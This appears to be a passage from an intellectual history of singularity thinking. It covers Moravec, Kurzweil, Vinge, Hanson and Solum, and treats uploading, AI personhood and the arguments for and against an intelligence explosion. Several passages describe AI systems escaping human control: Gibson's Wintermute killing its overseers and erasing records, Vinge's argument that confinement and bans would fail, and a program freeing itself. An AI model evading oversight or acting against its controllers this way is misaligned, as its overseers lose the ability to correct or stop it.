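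Moravec also argued that engineers could find the programs by trial and error, because evolution had produced intelligence in no more than 10^18 "survival experiments". A million laboratories, each running one experiment per second, would need about 32,000 years to run that many. His argument therefore depends on engineers choosing much better experiments than random mutation produces, which seems likely, though nobody could say how much better.

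### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec treated faster doubling as a fact about the computer industry, but Kurzweil saw it as part of a general law. According to his law of accelerating returns, an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. He applied the law to living things and to technology, which he thought had taken over as the leading edge of evolution.

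In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil said that computing power had doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. He said that computing had taken ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that the industry was now adding that much every day.

The figures describe computers well enough, but they do not establish a law of evolution. Kurzweil also said that components were shrinking by a steady factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension. At that rate, the number of components that fit in a given area of a flat chip grows about 31-fold a decade, or almost exactly one doubling every two years. The yearly doubling therefore had to come partly from other improvements, such as faster switching and better designs, and nothing in the law guarantees that those will continue.

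In his first book on the subject, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil used the speed of chess computers to predict that one would take the world championship in 1998. Deep Blue won in 1997. The forecast was a good test of his method because the strength of chess programs depends heavily on speed, but for the same reason it is weaker evidence about abilities that nobody knew how to program. Kurzweil also said he had predicted that a network like the World Wide Web would emerge in the late 1990s.

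In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the processing power of a human brain by about 2019, and of a thousand brains by 2029. By then, he thought, machines would claim to be conscious and most people would believe them. His date for matching the brain was earlier than Moravec's, even though he thought the brain did far more computing. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's revised figure, but if computing power doubled every year, it would grow by that factor in less than eight years.

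### Objections to thinking machines

Two well-known critics argued that faster computers would not help. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese, and by matching the shapes of the symbols he sends back perfect answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The most common reply is that the man is only part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not know any Chinese.

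Even if Searle is right, his Chinese room argument does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. He grants that the room gives perfect answers, and a machine could design better machines without understanding anything in his sense. Moravec thought that a mind becomes visible only in the behaviour of the whole, and noted that a brain does not look intelligent under a microscope either.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that no program can do everything a mathematician can. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of mechanical rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. A mathematician who trusts the rules can see that this statement is true, so Penrose concluded that mathematical insight cannot come from following such rules. Critics replied that the mathematician must first know that the rules are consistent, which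 nobody could check if human reasoning were itself a very complicated program with occasional errors. Penrose's argument also leaves open how much useful work a program could do before it reached such a limit.

Critics who raised a third objection accepted that machines could think but disputed how much computing power this would take. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might leave computers short by a factor of ten billion, or about 33 doublings.

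Estimates of the computing power needed to match the retina differed widely, depending on how much of its biology was to be simulated. A Physics Forums thread, also titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 *Byte* article in which John Stevens wrote that a Cray would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in one retinal nerve cell. If "several" means three, simulating ten million such cells in real time would take about 180 billion Crays. Moravec thought a single Cray 2 could do the retina's job, because he counted only the computing needed to produce the same output and ignored the underlying chemistry.

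Paul Hughes, commenting on Moravec's 1998 paper, suggested that microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, might do much of the brain's computing. Moravec used the same reasoning as before, replying that his comparison already included every mechanism that contributes to the retina's output, unless the retina "provides results no one yet suspects". This answer works well for the retina but less well for the rest of the brain, whose output nobody could measure in the same way. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, pointed out that the retina is flat and unusually specialised. Moravec agreed that it was not typical and said that his figure could be too high or too low.

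The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned whether computer speed was what limited AI. Moravec had attributed the field's slow progress to researchers' computers, most of which stayed at about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Hanson asked why, if that were so, the field should not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. He added that many researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, which faster chips do not supply.

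Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers sharing the same budget would have enough computing power by year 14, but he doubted that so few people could do enough trial and error. He still believed that, under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the pace of progress. But his answer makes the date depend on both hardware and the number of experiments, for which he had no trend line.

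### Successors, tools or the same people

Drexler wanted AI to remain a tool for human purposes. He hoped that assemblers would bring wealth, repair the body and let people settle space. He saw runaway replicators and governments with too much power as the main threats to this future, so in his account a world where machines replaced people would be a failure of planning.

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that people would add computing to their brains and that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. On this view, no separate species would leave people behind, but he thought that people who refused the implants would be unable to take a meaningful part in conversations with those who had them.

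Moravec accepted that machines would replace people and did not think this was a tragedy. He argued that people pass on both genes and culture, and that culture already carries far more information. Intelligent robots, "the children of our minds", would let culture continue without biology. They would move into space and leave the Earth as a kind of nature reserve for people.

Moravec's comparison of the machines with children makes the change sound gentler than his own predictions justify. He wrote that the machines would share human goals but slowly develop purposes of their own, and he did not explain what would keep the two compatible. Searle's objection also applies here, because if the machines had no inner life, human culture would continue with nobody to enjoy it. Moravec admitted that life on the reserve might seem pointless to people who had to hear about their descendants' discoveries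 in "baby-talk". He proposed that people who wanted to join the machines could become uploads.

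## People as software and software as a legal person, 1982 to 1999

Moravec's proposal that people join the machines works only if a program copied from somebody's brain would still be that person. It also depends on the law, since a program's owner can normally copy, sell or delete it. Novelists began to explore both problems several years before *Mind Children*, and in the 1990s a law professor and an economist worked out some of the consequences.

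### Cobb Anderson's new body

The American mathematician Rudy Rucker wrote his novel *Software* in 1980 and published it in 1982. Its hero, Cobb Anderson, designed the ancestors of the boppers, a race of intelligent robots on the Moon. In the timeline in Rucker's *Notes for Freeware*, the first robots gain their freedom in 1995, one of them leads a revolt in 2001, and Cobb is convicted of treason for his part in it. By 2020 the boppers want to make him immortal.

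They do this by eating his brain, analysing the contents and putting the resulting software in control of a robot body. Rucker's *Rudy Predicted Software Immortality* reprints the passage in which Cobb wakes up. Cobb reasons that the brain is hardware, while memories, habits, opinions and skills are software, so everything has gone to plan. He is angry anyway, and kicks a hole in the bathroom door. Then he realises that his mind is not inside the robot. It runs on a supercooled computer in an ice-cream truck, which follows him around and steers his body by remote control. He now depends on a machine he does not control.

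Rucker had developed the idea partly in conversations with Kurt Gödel, whose theorem Penrose later used to argue the opposite. By 1977 Rucker had begun to think that if a machine could copy all of a person's behaviour, "both internal and external", there would be nothing left to add, and that consciousness might be no more than existence. On this view Cobb's copy is conscious more or less by definition, but it remains unclear which copy would be Cobb if the boppers ran two.

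Rucker says he was the first to write about software immortality in a semi-realistic way, though he acknowledges earlier science fiction on the theme. Vinge also has a claim to being first, because Debby Charteris becomes an upload in his *True Names*, which came out a year before Rucker's *Software*.

In his 1986 story "Soft Death", Rucker described a simpler method. A customer talks for a couple of weeks to a "lifebox" the size of a cigarette packet, which asks him questions and links his memories together. His descendants can then question the box. Rucker did not expect a lifebox to reason, but he thought saving a person's memories might in a sense be enough, because the links among them show how that person moves from one thought to the next. A lifebox would preserve a good deal for the family, but it would do much less for the customer because he would still die.

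### Replacing a brain piece by piece

A sceptic can say that the boppers killed Cobb and built a machine that remembers being him. Moravec designed a procedure with no obvious moment of death. In the version from *Mind Children*, which *Pattern Identity* summarises, a robot surgeon rests a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain and scans the first few millimetres. Moravec's essay *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes the same operation from the patient's point of view. In outline, it goes as follows:

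1. The patient stays awake under a local anaesthetic. A computer powerful enough to run a human mind stands beside the table, with no program in it.
2. The surgeon measures the structure and chemistry of about 100 neurons near the surface, and writes a program that models them.
3. Fine connections give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so that the surgeon and the patient can compare the results.
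4. The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent and removes the neurons.
5. The surgeon works inward until the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer. The old body dies, and the surgeon connects the computer to a new one.

A brain with 100 billion neurons contains a billion such clumps. Replacing one per second would take about 32 years, so the surgeon would have to replace many at once, and the patient could test only a tiny share of them. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* describes a suitable tool, a manipulator that branches repeatedly into billions of fingers, each a few nanometres wide.

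Moravec's argument relies on each step being small. Hardly anyone believes that losing 100 neurons ends a person's life, and replacing them with a working substitute should do even less harm. If one replacement preserves the person, a billion replacements should too. But small steps can add up to a large change, as when somebody removes a heap of sand one grain at a time.

The button is also weaker evidence than it seems. The patient's report comes from the rest of the brain, which receives the same signals from an accurate program as from the tissue it replaces. The patient will therefore report that nothing has changed, even if their experience is fading. Searle could accept every result of the test and still deny that the finished program understands anything.

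Others doubted that copying the connections between neurons would be enough. In October 1999 Robert Bradbury wrote in an email discussion, *Re: AI motivations & Self-rewiring*, that he did not see how gradual replacement could fail unless neurons were somehow magical. Phil Osborn replied that a mind also depends on hormones and on thousands of substances that act on the brain, and that it is "part of a living system". This is a good objection to a crude simulation, but Moravec's surgeon also measures chemistry, so the objection mostly means that the procedure would be harder.

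Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, not the material that carries them. If he is right, the slow operation is unnecessary, because a copy made all at once would preserve the person just as well. He would also have to accept that two copies made together are both the same person, at least until their experiences differ.

### Slow and costly Copies

In *Permutation City* (1994), by the Australian novelist Greg Egan, uploads are called Copies and must buy computing power on a competitive world market. In the middle of the twenty-first century, even the fastest Copy runs seventeen times more slowly than a living person, so it experiences about three weeks in a calendar year. Rich Copies can afford this top speed, while poor ones run even more slowly. Some poor Copies meet in "Slow Clubs", where everyone slows down to match the slowest member present.

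The law in the novel does not treat Copies as people. Before they die, the rich set up trusts to pay for their computing, but their Copies remain exposed to anyone who can change the law, outbid them for processors or switch the machines off. Paul Durham, one of the main characters, exploits their fear of this by offering them a refuge that needs no hardware.

Durham bases his offer on an experiment. A Copy of him counts to ten while the computer changes how it calculates the Copy's brain. It calculates fewer moments for each second of the Copy's experience, then calculates them in a scrambled order, and then spreads the work over machines around the world. The Copy notices nothing. Durham concludes that a run of the program is the same mind because of the pattern that connects its states, wherever and whenever each state occurs. He then goes further and reasons that the pattern could assemble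 itself from unrelated events scattered through the universe like dust. He starts a simulated world for his customers and expects it to continue after he turns off the computer, which it does.

The experiment has the same weakness as Moravec's button. If the computer produces the same states, the Copy makes the same report, so the counting could not have revealed a difference. The scrambled order is also a problem, because a program usually has to calculate each state from the one before. If something has already worked through the states in order, perhaps the experience happened then. Under the dust theory, scattered events would also contain every chaotic pattern as well as the orderly ones, so a Copy would have no reason to expect its next moment to make sense.

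The Copies in *Permutation City* depend on the outside world for most of the story, unlike the societies that live as software in Egan's later *Diaspora* (1997).

### An AI with Swiss citizenship

In *Neuromancer* (Gibson, 1984), the American-Canadian writer William Gibson imagined the legal position of a program that was never a person. A hacker called Case learns that his real employer is Wintermute, an AI in Berne. It has "limited Swiss citizenship", but the family company Tessier-Ashpool owns its software and the mainframe it runs on. Another character finds this absurd and compares it to owning a man's brain and everything he knows while his thoughts have Swiss citizenship.

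Gibson does not list the rights that come with this citizenship. An AI can apparently earn money and buy time for its own projects, such as writing cookbooks. It can also stand trial. But every AI has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead", and a special police force named after Alan Turing keeps a register of AIs and erases any that try to make themselves more intelligent.

The Turing police arrest Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence" and want him to testify against Wintermute in Geneva. Their law resembles an attempt to prevent Good's intelligence explosion, because it lets people build and own intelligent machines but forbids the machines to improve. The law fails partly because Wintermute can act before a court does. Wintermute kills the three agents who arrest Case, using machines such as a small pilotless aircraft. It then joins with Neuromancer,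 the company's other AI, and the combined mind deletes the evidence from the Turing records. The family that owns Wintermute was no safeguard either, since one of its members had apparently built the wish for freedom into the AI.

The novel also contains a copied person with even less protection. The Flatline, the character who mocks Wintermute's citizenship, is a recording that reproduces a dead hacker's skills, obsessions and reflexes. Asked whether it is sentient, it answers that it feels as if it is, but is "just a bunch of ROM", or read-only memory, and unlikely to write a poem. A media company keeps it in a storage locker until Case's team steals it, and the Turing agents plan to erase it without a trial. On the last page, Case glimpses a copy of himself, made without his permission, living in the network.

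### Programs that free themselves

In "Valentina", by Joseph H. Delaney and Marc Stiegler, a program uses company law to win her freedom. According to Telltale Books' *Valentina*, the novella appeared in *Analog* in May 1984 and was a finalist for the Hugo Award. Necessary Facts' blog post *All Volitional Beings Deserve Rights* (2013) describes the novel that grew out of it, in which Valentina, a self-aware program, forms a corporation to protect herself. She gains the rights of an artificial person under the law, then extends them to win her emancipation.

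This plan avoids the question of whether she is conscious, because forming a company requires no test of consciousness. But a corporation normally has human owners and officers who answer for what it does, and a court that looked beyond the papers would have to decide who Valentina is. Necessary Facts notes that filing the papers electronically was still science fiction when the book came out and later became routine. Charles Stross later wrote about self-running companies in *Accelerando* (2005).

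Asimov had approached the problem more directly in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). His robot earns money by carving wood, offers it to his owner in exchange for freedom, and wins a court's approval. He is recognized as human only much later, after altering his brain so that he will die.

### Solum's two court cases

The American law professor Lawrence Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, replaced the general question of whether machines can think with two imaginary legal disputes. He reprinted the conversation about Swiss citizenship from *Neuromancer* between parts of his argument, and cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. He explained that a person, in law, is anything with legal rights and duties. Companies qualify, courts have found ships "guilty", and an appeal court once appointed a lawyer to represent a family idol in India.

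The first dispute Solum considers involves a trustee, who holds and manages property for somebody else's benefit. At first, a program invests the money and pays the beneficiaries while a human trustee supervises. The program then becomes so good that trusts do worse when people overrule it, and the founders of new trusts instruct the trustee to follow its advice. Finally, one founder leaves out the human trustee to save the fee and avoid the risk of theft.

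An obvious difficulty is that a program cannot pay for its mistakes or go to prison. Solum answered that it could carry insurance against carelessness, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee. He also argued that a program unable to steal does not need the threat of prison. He admitted that this argument covers only deterrence, and that it makes little sense to say such a program deserves punishment.

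It is harder for a program to exercise judgement. Solum cited a legal handbook's example of a trustee told to buy Imperial Russian bonds, who must stop after the revolution makes them worthless. A trustee may also have to balance one person's need for income now against another's inheritance, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. He found no legal category for trustees who can handle only simple trusts, so under existing law an AI would need general competence to serve as a trustee.

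These answers are in tension. A program too simple to steal would probably keep buying the Russian bonds, and one clever enough to stop buying them might also be clever enough to steal. Solum conceded in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI could commit a crime on its own initiative, and mentioned a robot in *Mind Children* that breaks into a neighbour's house to reach a power supply.

In the other dispute, an AI sues its owner under the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which abolished slavery. The owner's lawyers argue that the AI lacks something that every person has. Solum considered six candidates:

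| What the AI is said to lack | Solum's reply |
|---|---|
| A soul | Courts in a society with many religions should not rely on a disputed religious belief |
| Consciousness | Nobody knows whether only neurons can produce it, and people already judge one another's consciousness by behaviour |
| Understanding of meaning | Jurors who deal with capable AIs every day would have little patience for Searle's Chinese room |
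| Feelings | These may depend on body chemistry or may be a kind of computation, and research had not settled which |
| Interests | People disagree too deeply about what makes a good life for a court to use this as a test |
| Free will | Human actions have causes too, and an AI could also act from reasoning and deliberation |

He accepted that behaviour could mislead. If scientists learned how brains produce consciousness and found that an AI only imitated the outward signs, a court would have good reason to reject its claim. The AI's case would be strongest if it behaved in the right way and its internal processes were similar to those of a human mind.

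The owner might also argue that people own what they make. Solum replied that parents make their children but do not own them, so the argument works only if the AI is not a person, which is what the court has to decide.

He gave less attention to the fear that AIs with legal rights might take over. He found it hard to take seriously and wrote that if the danger were real, the solution would be "not to create them in the first place". This is reasonable advice if a society can make and enforce that decision, but Good came to suspect that international competition would prevent it. The advice also does not help a court faced with a dangerous AI that already exists.

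Solum thought no satisfactory theory of personhood was available, and that an answer would have to wait until people had everyday experience of capable AIs. *Do Androids Dream?* (Hubbard, 2011) proposed a test. A machine would qualify for personhood if it could think and communicate in complex ways, had a sense of itself and a plan for its life, and could live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

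### Moravec's robot companies

Moravec was more concerned with making intelligent machines support people than with protecting the machines. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that competition would push companies to replace their workers and then their managers with machines, until some had no human staff. People would live on taxes paid by these companies, and the retirement age would in effect fall until it reached birth.

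Asimov's robots have three short laws, but Moravec wanted to build a detailed body of corporate law into the companies' minds. A company would want to obey it the way a person wants to eat. The law would require companies to pay their taxes, to split up if they grew too large, and to act together against any company that broke the rules. Human voters would still set the laws and taxes.

This scheme has an advantage over Gibson's Turing police because the companies enforce the rules on one another and at their own speed. But it assumes engineers can give a company a lasting wish to obey, and lawmakers can write rules that a much cleverer company cannot evade. Moravec expected control to weaken in space, where companies could escape taxation, change their own design and grow far beyond those on Earth.

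### Hanson's upload economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if AI proved very hard and uploads arrived first. The article appeared in *Extropy*, the journal of the Extropians, a movement that favoured life extension, self-enhancement and unlimited technical progress. Hanson thanked Moravec and Vinge, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

He argued that engineers could make an upload without understanding how a brain thinks. They would need a good model of each small part, such as a cell or a synapse, and a record of how the parts connect. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of computer without knowing how the program works. He warned that early uploads might go mad if the model left out details such as the hormones that regulate emotion.

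Hanson's uploads are much faster than Egan's Copies. He assumed that running a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions per second, ten times Moravec's 1999 estimate, and that Drexler's molecular computers were available. An upload could then have a body 7 millimetres tall, move and think about 260 times faster than a person, and use about 16 watts. Billions could live in one high-rise building, "if enough power and cooling were available". One billion would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large power stations.

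The economic argument depends more on copying than on speed. A child takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of a skilled worker can start work at once. In Hanson's example, contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an upload who is a contract lawyer thinks a copy's life would be worth living on $20,000, including its running costs and hardware repayments. A lender can profitably pay for one copy, and then another. The copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls until it approaches $20,000. An ordinary lawyer who needs $40,000 to live has to leave the profession, even though there are now more contract lawyers.

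A few uploads willing to be copied are enough to produce this result, as long as they cannot agree among themselves to keep wages high. Retraining helps workers little, because copies can borrow money to learn other trades. Hanson expected some delays while uploads learned jobs and the economy absorbed them, and thought janitors would be safe for longer than programmers. He also thought large families of copies might lack the variety needed for creative work.

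Wages could then fall further as the uploads' values changed. Investors would lend to the people who accepted the hardest terms, and those people would soon make up most of the population. A copy that ran out of money would face eviction from its hardware. Hanson expected the successful uploads to regard this as little worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, because they would lose only their experiences since the last copy. Wages would stop falling when nobody useful would accept less, or when a lower income would make workers less productive.

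Hanson did not consider this a disaster. He argued that a person who chooses to make many poor copies prefers them to one rich copy, just as parents accept the expense of children. The comparison is somewhat convincing because the original and the copy want the same things at the moment of copying. It is less so when lenders have selected the people who ask for least, and it does not apply to stolen copies. Hanson warned that pirates might make millions of these and torture them into working as slaves.

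The gains for everyone else would depend on what they own. Cheap labour would increase total wealth, so people with shares, land or loans to uploads could stop working and still grow richer. A household that earns $40,000 from work and $10,000 from investments would need its investment income to rise fivefold to replace all its wages, and a household with no investments would have nothing to replace them. Hanson advised people to diversify their savings and even to sell shares of their future wages. If voters demanded more, he thought governments should tax uploads and compensate the losers rather than forbid copying. He admitted that political systems had often failed to make such bargains.

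He also argued against delaying uploads. Computers would become cheaper while governments hesitated, so the first few dozen uploads could make billions of copies of themselves and take almost every job before others had a chance. This is a reason to avoid a sudden start, but it assumes that governments would use the extra time badly, when they could use it to spread the ownership of capital, on which his case for general benefit depends.

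Hanson thought that uploads were unlikely to revolt if they could live, work, borrow and lend among ordinary people. He pointed out that short people do not rise up against tall people, partly because they have tall friends and might be the next victims themselves. Rebellions are more common among slaves and segregated groups, so he considered it "especially unwise" to treat uploads as property, and said in a footnote that the same applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. His argument for legal rights therefore does not depend on proving that a program is conscious. But it is strongest while uploads still need ordinary people as customers, lenders or friends, and he forecast that those people would become a shrinking part of the economy.

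## Vinge's 1993 essay, argument by argument

Vinge presented "The Coming Technological Singularity", subtitled "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", at VISION-21, a symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993 and sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter, and Vinge let anyone copy or translate the full text. He annotated the essay in 2003, and the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* published it with those notes in 2013.

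### Four routes and a date range

Vinge listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

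Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. But the routes are not independent, because they share a need for better computer hardware. Vinge said that the first three depend on it, and in his notes of 2003 he added that the fourth does too, indirectly, so all four could fail if hardware stopped improving. At a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) still called the breadth of research one of the strongest arguments for the singularity, because hundreds of thousands of researchers were working on one route or another, many without knowing it.

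In 1993 Vinge thought the internet was developing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else. He cited Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, as evidence. He believed computer systems would already have collapsed under their own complexity without the advice that support staff found there. Usenet did make its users more capable, but that is very different from a network having its own mind. By 2003 he was asking whether such a combination of people and machines would be self-aware at all.

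Vinge based his dates mainly on the trend in hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising superhuman machines within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated this range in 2003 and 2010 but never gave a probability for it.

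For the AI route, the range is tighter than it looks. Vinge cited an estimate that hardware would match the brain ten to forty years after 1992, or between 2002 and 2032. He also expected many false starts in the software, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware was "substantially more powerful" than the brain. He thought a slow mind on weaker hardware, like the Mailman in *True Names*, was possible but far-fetched. If computers matched the brain in 2017, the middle of that estimate, and programmers needed a hundred times more power, they would have to wait another 13 years, until 2030, assuming power doubled every two years.

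### The comparison with evolution

Vinge argued, by analogy with evolution, that progress would become much faster once superhuman minds were driving it. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by whether the animal lives or dies. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such mental experiments at much higher speeds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. He expected changes that had seemed a million years away to arrive in the next century, "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

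The comparison gives a good reason to expect faster progress because it identifies what speeds up, which is the testing of ideas. But it has the same limit as Drexler's argument about automated engineers: some ideas still need slow tests in the real world. The rise of humanity was abrupt only by the standards of evolution. People much like those of today lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone invented writing, so the precedent does not suggest a change within days.

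Vinge nevertheless took very fast change seriously. In 2003 he distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the passage to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. His example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983). In a 2008 essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, which Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity* quotes, he gave two reasons for thinking a hard takeoff possible. One was again the rise of humans, and the other was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which in January 2003 infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. The worm shows how fast a finished program can spread, but it is little evidence of how long a machine would need to design a better mind. Good's argument also left that step open, and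 Hanson and others disputed it in 1998.

By 2010 Vinge preferred another precedent, the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago. He thought the coming decades might produce as much variety in minds as those millions of years had produced in bodies. This comparison suggests many successors to humanity instead of one, and he wondered whether the first to arrive would block the rest.

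### If the singularity never comes

Before arguing that nobody could stop the singularity, Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that it might not happen if Penrose or Searle was right to doubt that machines could have minds, or if single neurons did far more computing than most people believed. Hardware would then stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers couldn't automate the complicated work of designing the next generation of chips. People would have very powerful computers, but none would ever become conscious.

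Vinge compared the result to *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted a comfortable end to progress. Stent himself said that superhuman intelligence would upset his forecast.

In 2003 Vinge wrote that he had left out the strongest objection. Even with enough hardware, people might be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind, because large software projects become too complicated to manage. He offered a "semi-whimsical" counterpart to Moore's law, in which the maximum effectiveness of software grows with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then raise that maximum by the same amount, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software. If a computer went from a million operations per second to a billion, the maximum effectiveness of its software would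 rise by only half, since the logarithm rises from 6 to 9.

Vinge had no data for this rule, and it describes software that people write by hand. He thought engineers might get around it by using methods from biology to "teach" a machine or let it develop like an embryo. He therefore suggested watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological ideas to large networks and parallel computers.

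Four years later, Vinge (2007) developed the objection into a future history in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation. In the "Age of Failed Dreams" he described, ever larger software projects collapse, customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law ends although physics would allow it to continue. He imagined ageing enthusiasts in 2040 wandering around old people's homes, asking where the singularity is.

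Vinge sketched three ways history might go on from there. In the first, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War returns, made worse by environmental stress, and ends in a war that could destroy civilisation. The second is a golden age like Stent's, with a peaceful fall in population and a high standard of living for everyone. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He feared this was much more plausible than the golden age.

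This is a clear change from 1993, when the only future Vinge described without a singularity was comfortable. According to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary, his main worry was that humanity is running a single, narrow experiment on one planet. He therefore wanted self-sufficient settlements in space, and urged people to reject any major human spaceflight programme that did not first aim to make launches at least ten times cheaper.

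Vinge's forecast hardly changed. Brand reported in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge opened the talk by saying a singularity in the next few decades was still the most likely outcome. In his own notes, Vinge more carefully called it the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome. The difference is large because he thought many catastrophes were plausible, and someone could accept the wording in his notes while believing disaster was more likely than a singularity.

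### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

"But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote in 1993. He mentioned the law in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against building a machine in the likeness of a human mind, and argued that real laws of this kind would not work. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
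2. A government that forbids an advance gives up the advantage, while its rivals remain free to pursue it.
3. A ban therefore only ensures that "someone else will get them first".
4. Progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it.

Step 1 conflicts with an earlier passage in the essay, where Vinge criticises Good for treating an ultraintelligent machine as a tool. Vinge writes that it would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, whoever builds it first gains no lasting advantage, and a government that believed him would have no competitive reason to build one. The argument still works if nobody can tell which advance will produce such a machine. Vinge expected this, and imagined surprised researchers protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they had only been adjusting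 some parameters.

Step 2 assumes that rivals can carry on in secret or without punishment. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and ran a large secret programme anyway. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could afford them, partly because bombs need scarce materials and large plants that inspectors can look for. A ban on superhuman machines would probably fail if anyone could build them on ordinary computers, and would have a better chance if building them took rare and expensive equipment. Vinge did not discuss which of these was more likely.

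The earlier steps also don't fully support the conclusion. If all governments were truly afraid, they could punish cheats together, making the "someone else" in step 3 harder to find. Even a ban that eventually fails may delay the event for decades. The argument is best read as a warning that a ban by one or a few countries would not hold for long.

Vinge did not think that physical confinement or built-in rules would keep superhuman machines safe. He argued that minds much faster than their keepers would eventually get around any confinement. He also argued that strict enough rules would make machines less capable than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous, unrestricted machines. He was responding to Drexler, who hoped such machines could be contained.

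### Weak and strong superhumanity

In the same passage, Vinge separated two meanings of "smarter than human". By weak superhumanity he meant a human-level mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity would be "more than cranking up the clock speed", a mind that is better in kind. He admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like. To show that the difference matters, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living.

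At a million times normal speed, the dog would live through those thousand years in about nine hours, but it still would not have discovered arithmetic. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence was really about weak superhumanity. Drexler's automated engineers and Hanson's uploads both fit this description.

The example shows that speed cannot always make up for a lack of ability, but not that there is another gap above people like the one between people and dogs. People already use writing, mathematics and cooperation to solve problems that no individual could hold in mind, and it is unclear what would remain beyond a human mind with unlimited time and paper.

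Weak superhumanity is more important than Vinge suggests because a fast human, unlike a fast dog, could study its own brain. In 1993 he remarked that speeding up a dog's mind might have a different result if somebody cleverly rewired the dog first. A fast human mind could try to rewire itself, so the weak kind of superhumanity might lead to the strong kind. He doubted that it would have long to try, since he expected a weakly superhuman mind to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". But a mind running a million times faster than a person's would experience nearly 60,000 years in three weeks.

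Vinge believed that the best guesses about life after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity rather than weak. If only weak superhumanity were possible, a novelist or economist could describe the new world by speeding up the present one, as Hanson did.

### Human-level minds as components

Vinge thought that if nobody could prevent or confine the singularity, the outcome could be "pretty bad." Physical extinction was one possibility. He also recalled Drexler's remark that governments with such powerful technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

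Vinge thought the uses superhuman minds would have for roughly human-level intelligence might be more frightening than extinction. Such intelligence could run independent devices or the lower functions of a larger mind. Drawing on Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1985), which explains a mind as a collection of simpler parts, he suggested that a strongly superhuman mind would have some very competent parts. Some might spend their existence processing signals and be "more like whales than humans". Others might be very humanlike, but so single-mindedly devoted to a task that a doctor of the 1990s would have put them in a mental hospital.

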